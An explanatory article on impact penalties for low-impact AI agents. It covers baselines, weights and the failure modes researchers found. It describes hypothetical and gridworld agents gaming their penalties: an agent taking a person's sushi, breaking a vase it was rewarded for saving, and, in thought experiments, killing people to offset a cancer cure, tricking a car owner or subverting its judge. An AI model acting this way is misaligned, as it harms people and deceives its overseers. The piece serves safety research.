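# How low-impact AI agents can offset their own results or reach large harms through small permitted steps

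## What is a low-impact agent, and how is its impact scored?

A low-impact agent is a proposed kind of AI system that carries out a task while changing the rest of the world as little as it can. Its designers reward it for the task and subtract an impact penalty, which grows with the change the agent makes to its environment. AI safety researchers proposed the design to address side effects, which Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as impacts on the environment that the agent does not need for its objective. The main experiments use gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes impact penalties as limited to fairly simple environments like these, because existing measures require the agent to observe the state of its world.

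The argument for penalising change in general starts from the difficulty of listing every harm an agent should avoid. In the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, an enchanted broom is ordered to fill a cauldron, and soon a legion of brooms is pouring in water long after the cauldron has overflowed. The apprentice could have added a clause about the floor, but the next order would have needed another clause for some other damage. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of a powerful AI told to cure a person's cancer, which could satisfy the instruction by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. A designer can add "and don't kill anyone", but the more the system can do, the more such clauses the designer has to think of in advance. A penalty on any kind of change requires less foresight. It would apply to the flooded floor even if nobody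 had mentioned floors, because a flooded floor differs a great deal from a dry one.

The agent still has to act, and acting changes the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a vase and an omelette. A robot crossing a room by the shortest path will break a vase that stands in the way, and a robot making an omelette will break some eggs. Both acts are irreversible, but the first robot can take a slightly longer route around the vase, while the second cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible acts would save the vase but also forbid the omelette. The method therefore penalizes change without forbidding any act outright.

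Change may not be a good stand-in for harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives an argument that it is, taken from work by Rohin Shah and colleagues: people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. The paper also shows how this reasoning can fail. If an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of the plant's waste, it will prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of oxygen. Krakovna thinks an impact measure with no human preferences in it at all probably cannot be useful. She hopes more modestly for an agent that may not do exactly what people want but at least does not turn the Earth into paperclips.

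### Where the idea came from

Stuart Armstrong proposed an early version in a 2012 blog post called *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He imagined an AI whose only act is to write the source code for a second AI. The code travels down a wire, and a random event has a small chance of erasing it on the way. Armstrong proposed penalising the first AI for the difference between the future in which the second AI runs and the future in which it never exists. To measure that difference, he suggested tracking a huge number of unrelated quantities, such as the GDP of every country and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. An AI would find it hard to transform the world without affecting some of them, though he granted that it was possible in theory.

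Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments that small acts have effects that spread through chaotic systems such as the weather. He argued that an AI penalised for all such effects would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to return the world to the course it would have taken without the AI. Giving an AI a huge penalty to minimise looked to him like "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power". Another commenter replied that the AI can always choose to do nothing, so if the task is worth at most 1, it will never accept a plan whose penalty exceeds 1. On this view, the designers need a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1. They still had to find such a measure, and it also had to allow some useful plan. Yudkowsky wrote up his objections at greater length in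 2016.

By then Armstrong and Levinstein had given the idea the form it still has, *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is the value of the task, *R* is the penalty for impact and μ is a weight. They capped *u* but not *R*, so that no gain on the task can outweigh an enormous impact. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. Krakovna recalls their paper as the first to use the comparison with inaction, although Armstrong's wire already contains it.

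All of this work was theoretical. Krakovna and colleagues were able to run the idea by applying it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

### The penalty formula and its weight

In reinforcement learning, a state is a full description of the world at one moment, which might include a robot standing in a doorway and an unbroken vase. At each step the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has assigned to what just happened. One available action is the null action, which the papers call noop. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that one step.

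In a gridworld, the null action is one of the moves available to the agent. Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing is much less well defined in the real world, and she counts this among the obstacles to using the method there. Doing nothing is also not always safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing.

With these pieces in place, the total reward at step *t* is

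*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁ ; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The second is the impact penalty, which compares the state that the action led to, *s*ₜ₊₁, with a baseline state, *s*′ₜ₊₁. The deviation measure *d* expresses the difference between the two as a number. The two best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, compare what the agent could still reach or achieve from each state. The weight β sets the penalty per unit of deviation. The penalty applies at every step, so a lasting change can be penalized repeatedly.

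An invented example shows how β affects a robot's choices. A household robot earns 10 for crossing the room and loses 1 if it takes the detour around the vase. It also earns 10 for making an omelette. A broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5, and for simplicity each penalty applies only once. Walking straight through the vase nets 10 − 0.5β, against 9 for the detour, so the robot spares the vase only if β is above 2. Making the omelette also nets 10 − 0.5β, against 0 for leaving the eggs alone, so the robot cooks only if β is below 20. The robot therefore does both only if β is between 2 and 20.

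A safe range from 2 to 20 is wide, but the range could be much narrower. If the detour lost the robot 9 points instead of 1, β would have to lie between 18 and 20. A cautious designer would start with a high β, at which the robot refuses to cook, and lower it until the robot begins to work. Going down from 25 in steps of 4, the designer would try 25 and 21, where the robot does nothing, and then 17, where it makes the omelette but also smashes the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same danger for a powerful AI, which might do nothing through a million small reductions in β and then become dangerous at the next one, which skips the safe range. They also suspect that in many cases no safe range exists. If people notice that the AI did anything, the news alone might alter economic policy or the later development of AI, and then the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

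The gridworld experiments could avoid this problem. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment. They kept the value that did best on a performance score, which reflected the designer's true wishes and was hidden from the agent. Such trials are safe in a simulation but would be too dangerous with a powerful agent in the real world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that an algorithm recalibrates while the agent runs, and offers formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

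### Three baselines

The choice of baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. In an example adapted from one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a vase sits on a conveyor belt, and the agent's task is to take it off. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and on the third move the vase falls off the end and breaks if it is still there. Suppose the agent waits for one step, takes the vase off with its second action, and then stands still.

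The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent was switched on, with the vase whole and at the head of the belt. This baseline stays the same however much time passes.

The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start. This comparison world moves along with the clock. From the third step on, the vase in it lies in pieces. (Armstrong and Levinstein's version differs slightly. They imagine an AI that nobody ever turned on, and the mere presence of an idle machine can affect its surroundings.)

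The stepwise inaction baseline is the world that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with its earlier actions unchanged. Just after the agent lifts the vase, the vase is still on the belt in the comparison world. One step later, the agent's latest action was to stand still, which is the null action, so the two worlds are the same and the penalty is zero. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, discusses a closely related version called the future inaction baseline.

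| | Just after the agent lifts the vase (step 2) | Three steps later (step 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | whole, off the belt | whole, off the belt |
| Starting-state baseline | whole, at the head of the belt | whole, at the head of the belt |
| Initial inaction baseline | whole, two squares along | broken |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | whole, two squares along | whole, off the belt |

### Interference, and the end of the starting-state baseline

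The starting-state baseline is the easiest of the three to compute because it doesn't require predicting what would have happened otherwise. It works well when the agent is the only source of change. When people or other processes also change the environment, the penalty counts those changes too, which gives the agent an incentive to prevent them. Preventing them for this reason is called interference.

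Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to test whether an agent interferes with events unrelated to its task. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it steps into the dish on the way and knocks it off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, no later state can contain that dish. If the penalty is based on which states were reachable at the start but no longer are, the agent is penalized exactly as if it had destroyed the dish itself. Knocking the dish off the belt keeps the sushi uneaten, so the penalty is smaller.

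The results support this. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi away, an agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8. The score fell to 0 with the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility as the deviation measure. A penalty meant to make the agent safer therefore led it to reliably take a person's food. One cruder deviation measure, which counts only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, did not produce interference here. Krakovna attributes this to an artefact of the gridworld, where the agent cannot restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and does not affect the agent's choice.

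Every penalty scored close to the best possible under both inaction baselines. The person also eats the sushi in those comparison worlds, so the agent is not penalized for it. Later authors have mostly agreed in rejecting the starting-state baseline. Naiff and Goel drop it early in their review because keeping the world so static does not seem desirable, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) rejects it for the same reason and adopts the stepwise baseline.

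The inaction baselines allow two other failures. When the penalty compares the actual world with one in which the agent never acted, the agent can lower it by undoing the good results of its own task (offsetting). An agent penalized for one step at a time can reach a dangerous end state through a series of steps that each score as small or permitted (splitting).

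## Why would a low-impact agent undo the results of its own task?

One objection that Yudkowsky wrote up in 2016 concerns an AI asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI finds a cure, and far fewer people die each year than would have died without it. Under the initial inaction baseline, that difference counts as the AI's impact. If the AI tracks the global death rate, it can lower its penalty by raising that rate again, for instance by killing as many people as the cure saves. Nobody would die of cancer, so the AI would still have done its task, and the death rate would be the same as if it had never acted.

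Suppose 1,000 people die every year in a town, 200 of them from cancer. If the agent had done nothing, the figure would have stayed at 1,000. After the agent cures cancer, the figure drops to 800, and the agent is penalized every year for the difference of 200 (ignoring that the people it cured will eventually die of something else). If the agent kills 200 people a year, the figure returns to 1,000 and this part of the penalty disappears.

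Whether the penalty treats 200 murders as a large impact in their own right depends on the deviation measure. A measure based only on the total number of deaths would not count the murders as a deviation. A more detailed measure, which also includes who died and when, would count the deaths of 200 healthy strangers, but it would also count every patient who lives past the date on which the cancer would have killed them. The agent would then match the baseline most closely by removing each patient's tumour and killing the patient on that date. It would still have a reason to kill, but the victims would be the patients instead of strangers.

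The lower death rate is a downstream consequence of the cure, and it is why anybody wanted the cure. Other downstream consequences are missing from the baseline too, such as hospitals losing income, the population growing, patients noticing that they feel well, and people who would have died going back to work or having children. An agent with this baseline has no reason to interfere with what people would have done anyway, such as eating the sushi in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld, but it does have a reason to interfere with how people react to its work. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that edits its programmers' minds so that they keep behaving as they would have if it had stayed idle.

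He also applied the argument to an AI that people use to make some catastrophe less likely. Reducing the risk changes the future enormously, and the AI could cancel that change by raising the risk back to its old level.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The conveyor belt in the earlier comparison of baselines comes from a gridworld called Vase, which Krakovna and colleagues built to isolate this behaviour. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and moving carries no penalty. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

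The agent receives a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off the belt. Under the initial inaction baseline, the vase in the comparison world soon falls off the end of the belt and breaks. From then on, the agent is penalized at every step because its own vase is still whole. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it fall. Both worlds then contain a broken vase, and the agent keeps the reward. On AXRP, Krakovna described this as putting the vase back to restore the world to its default state.

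Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent gets 50 for saving the vase and loses 1 for each step on which the vase differs from the one in the baseline. If it never touches the vase, it gets 0. If it lifts the vase and then stands still, the penalty lasts 18 steps and it ends with 50 − 18 = 32. If it instead puts the vase back so that it breaks, the penalty stops after 5 steps and it ends with 50 − 5 = 45, the highest of the three scores.

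This result is strange because the designers rewarded the agent to keep the vase intact, and an agent that did nothing would have left them no worse off. The agent has no preference for broken vases. It would put back any other object for the same reason, provided that the object fell off the end in the baseline.

### When undoing pays

The arithmetic generalises easily. Let *r* be the task reward and *c* whatever it costs the agent to undo its result. The penalty per step is the weight β times the deviation *d*, which for simplicity stays constant. The agent pays it for *n* steps if it leaves the result alone, and for only *m* steps if it undoes the result. The plans are then worth

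leaving it alone: *r* − β*dn*

undoing it: *r* − β*dm* − *c*

Undoing pays when

*c* < β*d*(*n* − *m*)

that is, when it costs less than the penalty it saves. In the example above, undoing saves 13 and costs nothing.

The task reward does not appear in this condition, so it only affects whether the agent starts the task. A designer who cares a great deal about the vase might raise the reward from 50 to 5,000, but the agent would collect the 5,000 and still put the vase back.

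The weight β appears in the condition, and raising it makes the problem worse, even though a higher β is the obvious response to an agent that changes too much. The following table varies the penalty per step and leaves everything else unchanged. Doing nothing is worth 0 in every row.

| Penalty per step | Leave the vase safe | Put the vase back | Advantage of putting it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 47.5 | 6.5 |
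| 1 | 32 | 45 | 13 |
| 2 | 14 | 40 | 26 |
| 3 | −4 | 35 | 39 |
| 12 | −166 | −10 | 156 |

At a penalty of 3 per step, saving the vase for good is worse for the agent than doing nothing, because the total penalty of 54 would exceed the reward of 50. The agent still lifts the vase, but only because it can break it afterwards. The same is true for any penalty between about 2.8 and 10 per step. Above 10, the penalty would exceed the reward even if the agent broke the vase afterwards, so it stays idle.

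A cautious designer who starts with a high β and lowers it would therefore see the agent do nothing at first, and then save the vase and smash it. Lowering β further does not help if putting the vase back doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the agent still avoids some penalty by doing so whenever the penalty is above zero. If putting the vase back reduced the agent's reward by 4, the agent would leave the vase alone once the penalty fell below about 0.3 per step. But a penalty that weak may no longer deter the side effects it was meant to prevent.

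Real tasks also don't end neatly after 20 steps. A reinforcement learning agent usually gives slightly less weight to rewards and penalties that lie further in the future. Suppose that each step counts 99% as much as the one before and the episode never ends. A penalty of 1 per step then adds up to 100, so saving the vase for good is worth 50 − 100 = −50. Breaking it after 5 steps limits the total penalty to about 4.9 and leaves the agent with 45.1. Extending the episode therefore makes the good plan worth much less but barely changes the value of the bad one. A cure for cancer is more like this case than the 20-step one because its effects last indefinitely.

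The deviation may also grow over time. Alexander Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the blog post that proposed attainable utility, compares the actual world and the initial inaction baseline to two diverging lines. As time passes, an agent with this baseline works more to preserve the options it would have had if it had never acted than to avoid new disturbances. In the formula, a growing gap means a larger *d* at later steps, so closing the gap early reduces the total penalty by more.

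### What the failure depends on

The agent has a reason to offset the good result only if it is penalized for achieving it, and some penalties would not apply to lifting the vase. Relative reachability can be set to count only the states that the agent has made unreachable, ignoring how many steps it takes to reach the others. The rescue then carries no penalty, because the agent can still reach every state with a broken vase by putting the vase back on the belt. If the measure also counts states that the agent has made reachable, it penalizes the rescue, because states with a whole vase are out of reach in the baseline. A measure that takes time into account penalizes it too, since the agent now needs a few extra steps to reach a state with a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the initial inaction baseline leads to offsetting whenever lifting the vase carries a penalty, and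 nearly all of their runs supported this.

The agent also has a reason to undo its result only if the penalty continues after the task is done. If it were penalized only once, when it lifted the vase, putting the vase back later would not reduce its penalty.

The agent keeps its reward of 50 whatever happens to the vase next, so it has no reason to leave the vase intact. Suppose it instead earned 3 for every step on which the vase was whole and off the belt. With a penalty of 1 per step, it would gain 2 per step by leaving the vase where it was, and it would lose that gain by breaking it. If the designer raised the penalty above 3, the agent would not lift the vase at all, so it would be useless but would not undo its own work.

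Continuing rewards would not have prevented the killings in the cancer case, though. An agent rewarded for every year without cancer deaths would have good reason to keep the cure in use, but it would lose no reward by killing people in some other way. A continuing reward protects only the part of the result that it measures, and the agent can still offset the rest. Designers could try to list and reward every consequence they want to keep, but the impact penalty was supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

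An agent also needs some means of undoing what it did. This is trivial in the Vase gridworld because breaking things is easy. Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* (2019), a set of situations for testing proposed penalties, describes a much harder case, in which an AI paints a car pink. The surprised owner posts about it online, which changes many computers and human minds in ways that are difficult to reverse. But before this happens, the AI can trick the owner into not realising that the car has changed colour.

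Filan points out that in the vase example, the hard-to-reverse event happens if the agent does nothing, whereas in the car example it follows from the agent's success. An agent that can easily restore the baseline may therefore wait to do so until it has its reward. If restoring the baseline would be difficult, the agent has to act before the consequences spread, by interfering with the people who would have produced them.

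The car case also shows that the problem remains without the weight β. Filan considers a rule under which the AI must complete the task and, subject to that, keep the world as similar as possible to one in which it was never active. Among the plans that get the car painted, the AI must choose the one with the least impact, so it tricks the owner however much effort that takes. It behaves like an agent with an unlimited β. Filan says that rules of this form will fail the car case. He knew of no published method that failed the vase case, although several of the combinations that Krakovna and colleagues tested do fail it.

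More capable agents have more ways to undo things. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might become able to edit people's brains so that they don't notice its effects, which it could not do during training. The agent could have had the incentive all along but not acted on it because *c* was too high. So if a weak agent leaves its results alone, that is poor evidence about what a stronger one would do with the same penalty.

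Returning to the baseline is harmful only when the baseline outcome is worse than the one the agent achieved. If the baseline is a closed door and the agent has left the door open, closing it is desirable. But people usually give an agent a task because they dislike what would happen otherwise. In the Vase gridworld, the vase breaks by default, and the agent's entire task is to prevent that. The starting-state baseline gives the agent no reason to break the vase, which starts out whole, but that baseline also led agents to take away a person's sushi.

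### Offsetting after the fact and offsetting in advance

In every version of the vase example so far, the agent acts, collects its reward and then undoes the result. Turner calls this ex post offsetting. In ex ante offsetting, the agent sets things up beforehand so that the penalty will later be reduced without further action. In his example, the agent builds a machine before the vase reaches the end of the belt. When the agent presses a button, the machine takes the vase off the belt and then puts it back. The agent gets the reward for the rescue, and the vase breaks without the agent doing anything more after it presses the button.

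*Towards a New Impact Measure* claims to prove in one line that its version of the penalty rules out ex post offsetting. The total penalty is a sum of absolute values, which can never be negative, so no later action can reduce the total. Putting the vase back, for example, does not remove the penalty for lifting it. The proof is convincing for penalties the agent has already incurred, but an earlier action may still reduce the penalty for a later one. Turner gives the example of a plan that would work very well but would cause people to react dramatically. The agent could accept the penalty for their reaction, or it could first act to reduce that reaction.

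He proposed a check called intent verification to deal with such cases. It penalizes any action that doesn't make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would, and the penalty is so large that the agent will never take the action. Putting the vase back doesn't help get it off the belt, so the check blocks that action. It would also block dampening people's reactions in advance if doing so contributed nothing to the task itself.

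The machine is a harder case because building it and pressing the button both help get the vase off the belt, and only the last part of what it does is objectionable. The check works best when every action is very small, because then at least one action in a devious plan should be useless for the task. Turner conceded that an action as large as "go to the store and buy food" could pass the check while hiding some offsetting. In that case, he would consider only plans that an agent with no impact penalty would follow, and halt such a plan when its impact became too great. Such an agent would care only about the task, so it would have no reason to build the second half of the machine. He thought something along these lines would probably work, but neither the argument nor his gridworld experiments establish this, and he said there were probably more ways to game the penalty than he had listed.

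In the comments on the post, Krakovna and Turner disagreed about people's reactions to an agent's actions under the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the agent has acted, those reactions are part of the comparison world, so Krakovna saw no reason for the agent to suppress them afterwards. It would still consider them before acting and prefer actions that cause fewer people to change what they do, which she thought was desirable. Turner agreed that it would be, if the agent went about it as a reasonable person would, but he worried about an agent that constrains people's reactions in advance as hard as it can. The car-painting AI might choose to paint at a time when it will not alarm anyone, or it might make sure that the owner never sees the car again. The incentive is the same in both cases, and the penalty itself does not account for how much the owner would mind each one.

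It is also unclear what should count as offsetting in advance. Some people would include the cure that kills each patient on the day the cancer would have, although the agent acts only once and never returns to undo anything. Turner was unsure about this example because he doubted that an action's effects can be separated cleanly into the result and its cancellation. A strict rule would also catch many ordinary activities. For example, an agent that builds a self-driving car to take somebody to work starts a chain of events and leaves the car to do the rest. If the penalty applied to each of the car's movements separately from the plan, the agent might not be able to build it. But if the rule allowed any arrangement made in advance, the agent could, with a little more preparation, achieve everything that ex post offsetting achieves.

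### Undoing an old change

Naiff and Goel also consider delayed offsetting, where an agent has already had a large impact and only later has a reason to reverse it. This could happen if the agent did not reason about low impact at the time, for example because its designers added the penalty in a later update, or if some other incentive outweighed the penalty when it acted. Either way, the initial inaction baseline now gives the agent a reason to reverse as much of its impact as possible, whatever harm the reversal may do.

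Naiff and Goel argue that reversing a change from long ago can be especially harmful, because other people may have made decisions based on it. They worry much less about the short term, where some undoing is welcome. Suppose an agent builds a wall to keep a river off low ground, and over the next ten years people build 300 houses there. The agent then receives an update with an impact penalty and the initial inaction baseline. In the comparison world, there is no wall and the ground floods every spring. Removing the wall would make the river match that world again, but it would also destroy the 300 homes.

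Washing away the 300 houses would bring the world closer to the baseline, because in the comparison world nobody builds on ground that floods every spring. The houses are part of the agent's impact, so the penalty gives it no reason to spare them. The residents are different, because they would have existed in the baseline and lived somewhere else. A sufficiently detailed measure would count their deaths or lost savings as new deviations. How much these deviations weigh against the wall, the dry ground and the houses depends on the measure, so the baseline alone does not protect the residents.

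The condition for undoing shows why this is dangerous. The cost *c* is only the cost to the agent, which might be an afternoon's work with an excavator. The residents' losses count only if they increase the deviation. Removing the wall in its first year would have flooded an empty field, but removing it now would harm the people who live there. The agent still has as much to gain from removing it, because it will be penalized at every future step while the wall stands.

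## Can the consequences of success simply be exempted from the penalty?

The obvious way to stop an agent from undoing its own good results is to stop penalizing it for them. The penalty would still apply to whatever the agent disturbs while it works, but not to the consequences of completing the task. In the Vase gridworld, the vase is intact because the agent rescued it, so putting it back on the belt would no longer reduce the agent's penalty. Unlike a reward for keeping the task done, the exemption would cover every downstream consequence without the designer having to name any.

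The exemption also preserves some useful incentives to undo side effects. In an example from Naiff and Goel, a robot that opens a door to get groceries still has a reason to close it, because the open door results from how the robot ran the errand, not from the groceries arriving.

In the Arbital article *Low impact*, Yudkowsky considers this exemption and thinks it allows too much. His example is an AI told to paint all cars pink. If it uses ordinary paint, owners will gasp when they see their cars, and nobody wants the AI to prevent that by obscuring their vision. But the AI could also coat the cars with pink, self-replicating nanomachines, which would keep copying themselves after the cars were pink and eat some bystanders. The gasps and the spread of the nanomachines both follow from the painted cars, so a rule that exempts everything downstream exempts both.

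The exemption can even make the agent prefer the nanomachines. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that spray-painting a city's cars pink causes a deviation of 20 through fumes and blocked streets, and the owners' surprise adds 5 afterwards. Releasing one droplet of nanomachines causes a deviation of 1 before the cars are pink and 1,000,000 after. If the penalty counts every deviation, it is 25 for spray-painting and 1,000,001 for the droplet, so the agent sprays. If it counts only deviations before the task is finished, it is 20 for spray-painting and 1 for the droplet, so the agent releases the droplet.

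An agent could exploit the same gap with ordinary equipment by building a device that switches on when its camera detects a pink car. Whatever the device does is then a consequence of the car being pink, even if it has nothing to do with painting the car.

### Telling welcome consequences from unwelcome ones

A designer could exempt only the consequences that people would welcome, which would include the gasps but not the spread of the nanomachines. But then the agent has to know which consequences people would welcome, and low impact was attractive because it seemed to avoid that question. Yudkowsky describes the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that an AI could learn with a manageable amount of training, while "avoid bad effects" depends on a complicated and fragile set of human values. If the agent can already tell good effects from bad ones reliably, its designers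 could train it to avoid the bad ones.

Removing the exemption brings back offsetting. It also causes a problem when success itself changes a great deal, as in Yudkowsky's example of the AI that makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the deviation measure runs from 0 to 100 and preventing the catastrophe alone scores 100. A careful plan and a reckless one then both score 100, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to be careful.

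Designers may need some human values even to decide what counts as a deviation. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI finds that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Naiff and Goel conclude that somebody has to specify which changes matter to people before anyone can measure impact.

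A penalty that draws on a few human values may still be much simpler than a full account of them, which weakens the dilemma somewhat. Yudkowsky thinks the intended idea of a small footprint may contain some subtlety and still have a far simpler core than "avoid bad impacts". Researchers might find a formula for it that survives years of scrutiny, or they might train an AI to make low-impact plans without ever having a formula, which he finds much more nerve-racking.

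### Consequences that most methods share

Yudkowsky also considers a criterion that does not refer to human values. The agent could treat a consequence as part of the task if most ways of doing the task would produce it, and as a side effect if few would. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead to people seeing that it is pink, but only a few lead to machines that keep replicating. He offers the criterion only as a hypothetical and asks what measure would make "most" and "few" precise.

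Which consequences are typical depends on how the agent counts the ways of doing a task, and it is hard to say how it should count them. Suppose a painting task can be done with ten kinds of ordinary paint or one kind of nanomachine, which can run any of 1,000 programs, 990 of which never stop replicating. If the agent counts each kind as one method, ten of the eleven methods are harmless and replication is unusual. If it counts each program as a separate method, 990 of the 1,010 methods replicate forever, so replication is the typical consequence and the agent is not penalized for it. A designer could weight each method by how often people use it, but this relies on human practice again and gives no guidance for a task that nobody has done, such as curing cancer.

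Even with a good way of counting, the criterion fails when the typical consequence is harmful. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that people tell to shut down a nuclear power plant. Suppose it has ten procedures available. Eight release 5 units of radioactivity, one releases 50, and a slow, careful one releases none. If the typical release of 5 is exempt, the agent has a reason to avoid the procedure that releases 50, but no reason to prefer the careful one to the eight ordinary ones. If the agent even slightly prefers to finish sooner, it will choose one of the eight and release 5 units.

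The result is worse if the designer uses the typical outcome as the baseline and penalizes departures in both directions. The careful procedure then differs from the baseline by 5 units, and the agent can lower its penalty by letting some radioactivity escape. Yudkowsky would want a low-impact AI to err on the side of preventing a release rather than aim for a typical one.

With the cars, people want the agent to leave the typical reaction alone, and with the plant they want it to do better than the typical result. This is because they don't mind some surprised car owners but do mind radiation. The share of methods that produce a consequence doesn't show whether people mind it.

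Some harms occur however a task is done. If a road can only go through a marsh, every plan for building it kills the frogs there, so the criterion exempts their deaths from the penalty. Without the exemption, a heavy enough penalty would make the agent refuse to build the road.

Yudkowsky lists five consequences that a value-free rule would have to sort correctly, and thinks that this seems difficult but might still be possible. The criterion handles most of them, provided that the methods are counted in a favourable way:

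| Consequence | Should the penalty count it? | Result if typical consequences are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| After a cancer cure, patients notice, hospitals lose income and the population rises | No | Exempt, because almost any cure does this |
| Shutting down a nuclear plant releases radioactivity | Yes | Exempt up to the typical amount |
| Pink nanomachines replicate and eat bystanders | Yes | Counted, if methods are grouped by kind |
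| Ordinary pink paint makes people gasp at their cars | No | Exempt |
| The AI's work makes a takeover by a hostile AI less likely | No | Exempt, if most ways of doing the work would help |

### Could the agent learn which changes matter?

A different proposal in the comments on *Low impact* is to let the agent learn from people which changes they would object to. The copy of the discussion on the forum LessWrong doesn't show who wrote each comment. The person defending the article is probably Yudkowsky, since they mention editing it and he created the page, but the critic is unidentified.

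The critic says the article compares low impact with a straw alternative, a list of forbidden effects. A more realistic agent would predict whether a person, if asked, would call a change problematic, and avoid the change if they probably would. Nobody would have to write the list. An agent that predicted badly would be unsure about many changes, and could respond by being cautious.

In this proposal, the size of a change is still useful as evidence that the change may be important to people. Suppose the agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important, and 1% of big changes are important. A reasonable learner will then predict importance at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. Suppose, for example, that a plan gains 5 and contains one big change, and that an important change would mean a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 10,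 so the agent should drop the plan or ask somebody. As long as the agent can learn only size, it behaves much like a low-impact agent.

As the agent learns more, it can distinguish between equally large changes, as the exemption requires. It might come to predict, for example, that people would welcome a fall in the death rate but object to a cloud of replicating machines. The critic argues that such a learner, used properly, would behave at least as well as an agent first taught a measure of impact. The critic adds that learning has a better track record than working things out by hand and fits existing systems more easily, and that low impact seems unlikely to have a clean theoretical specification.

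The defender answers that he never assumed an explicit list. He worries that teaching the whole category of things to avoid will fail. An agent might learn a peculiar version of the category that matches people's judgments on every training case, then go wrong when it gains new options. He compares this to the way the right pattern of static can fool a neural network. Searching for plans with a low penalty makes this failure more likely, because the agent is in effect searching for cases that its learned boundary gets wrong. People would have more reason to trust an explicit understanding of the core of low impact when the agent's options widened again.

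The critic and the defender both see a danger in moving from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans may be optimized to look low-impact, but they disagree about what would help. The critic asks whether the defender thinks people can specify a measure that holds up better in new situations than a learned one, or thinks a learner might fail to use such a measure even if it could. In the second case, the agent might instead find a rule that works better in simple environments and worse elsewhere.

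Alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) made a similar case for leaving such concepts to the learner, in an exchange with Yudkowsky about an AI that makes burritos. Yudkowsky had hoped that an AI could learn a cautious concept of a burrito from safe examples, so that it would avoid poisonous ones even if nobody had warned it about a particular toxin. Christiano felt hopeless about relying on the AI to extend the concept correctly by itself. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a judge would accept given enough time, where the judge is a process that people can run. If a cautious concept is easy to learn, an AI trained on the judge's verdicts can use it to earn reward, so nobody has to build it in.

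That argument depends on the judge. Yudkowsky asked whether it was supposed to be a machine that the AI could not subvert, either by seizing control of the reward or by using poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano replied that the key question was whether the judge had to be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the AI. If the judge checks only 1% of the burritos, it can put 50 times as much effort into each one as the AI did and still use only half as much effort in total. Christiano thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but he was not certain. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem in his approach.

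Large language models have since become good at predicting which ordinary consequences people would object to. This supports the critic's view that an agent can learn a lot about what matters to people, and it makes the gasping car owners an easy case. It is weaker evidence about strange plans that only a more capable agent would find, where the defender expects the boundary to fail. A written formula has one advantage for such plans, because people can look for its failures before anyone builds the agent, as Yudkowsky did when he worked out that an AI might cancel out the effects of a cancer cure by killing people. But nobody has yet written a formula that separates welcome consequences from unwelcome ones.

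### Ranking effects for human review

If the line turns out to depend on human values, Yudkowsky suggests that people could draw it themselves for each task. An ordinary task may have only a few further effects that people want to allow. For a cancer cure, they might allow patients to feel healthier and more people to be alive and using resources. The agent would then minimize all other effects.

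Operators would use the impact measure to decide which effects to review. Before the agent acts, they would see the effects of its plan listed in order of size, and they would approve or reject the large ones. For this to work, the measure must not miss any effect that a person would consider large, but it doesn't have to distinguish good effects from bad ones. In the pink-car case, the list would include both the owners' surprise and the spread of the nanomachines, and a person could tell them apart at once. This use is much more modest than telling an agent to minimize impact and trusting the result, but *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* points out that defenders can answer some criticisms by saying that impact penalties were never meant as a complete solution.

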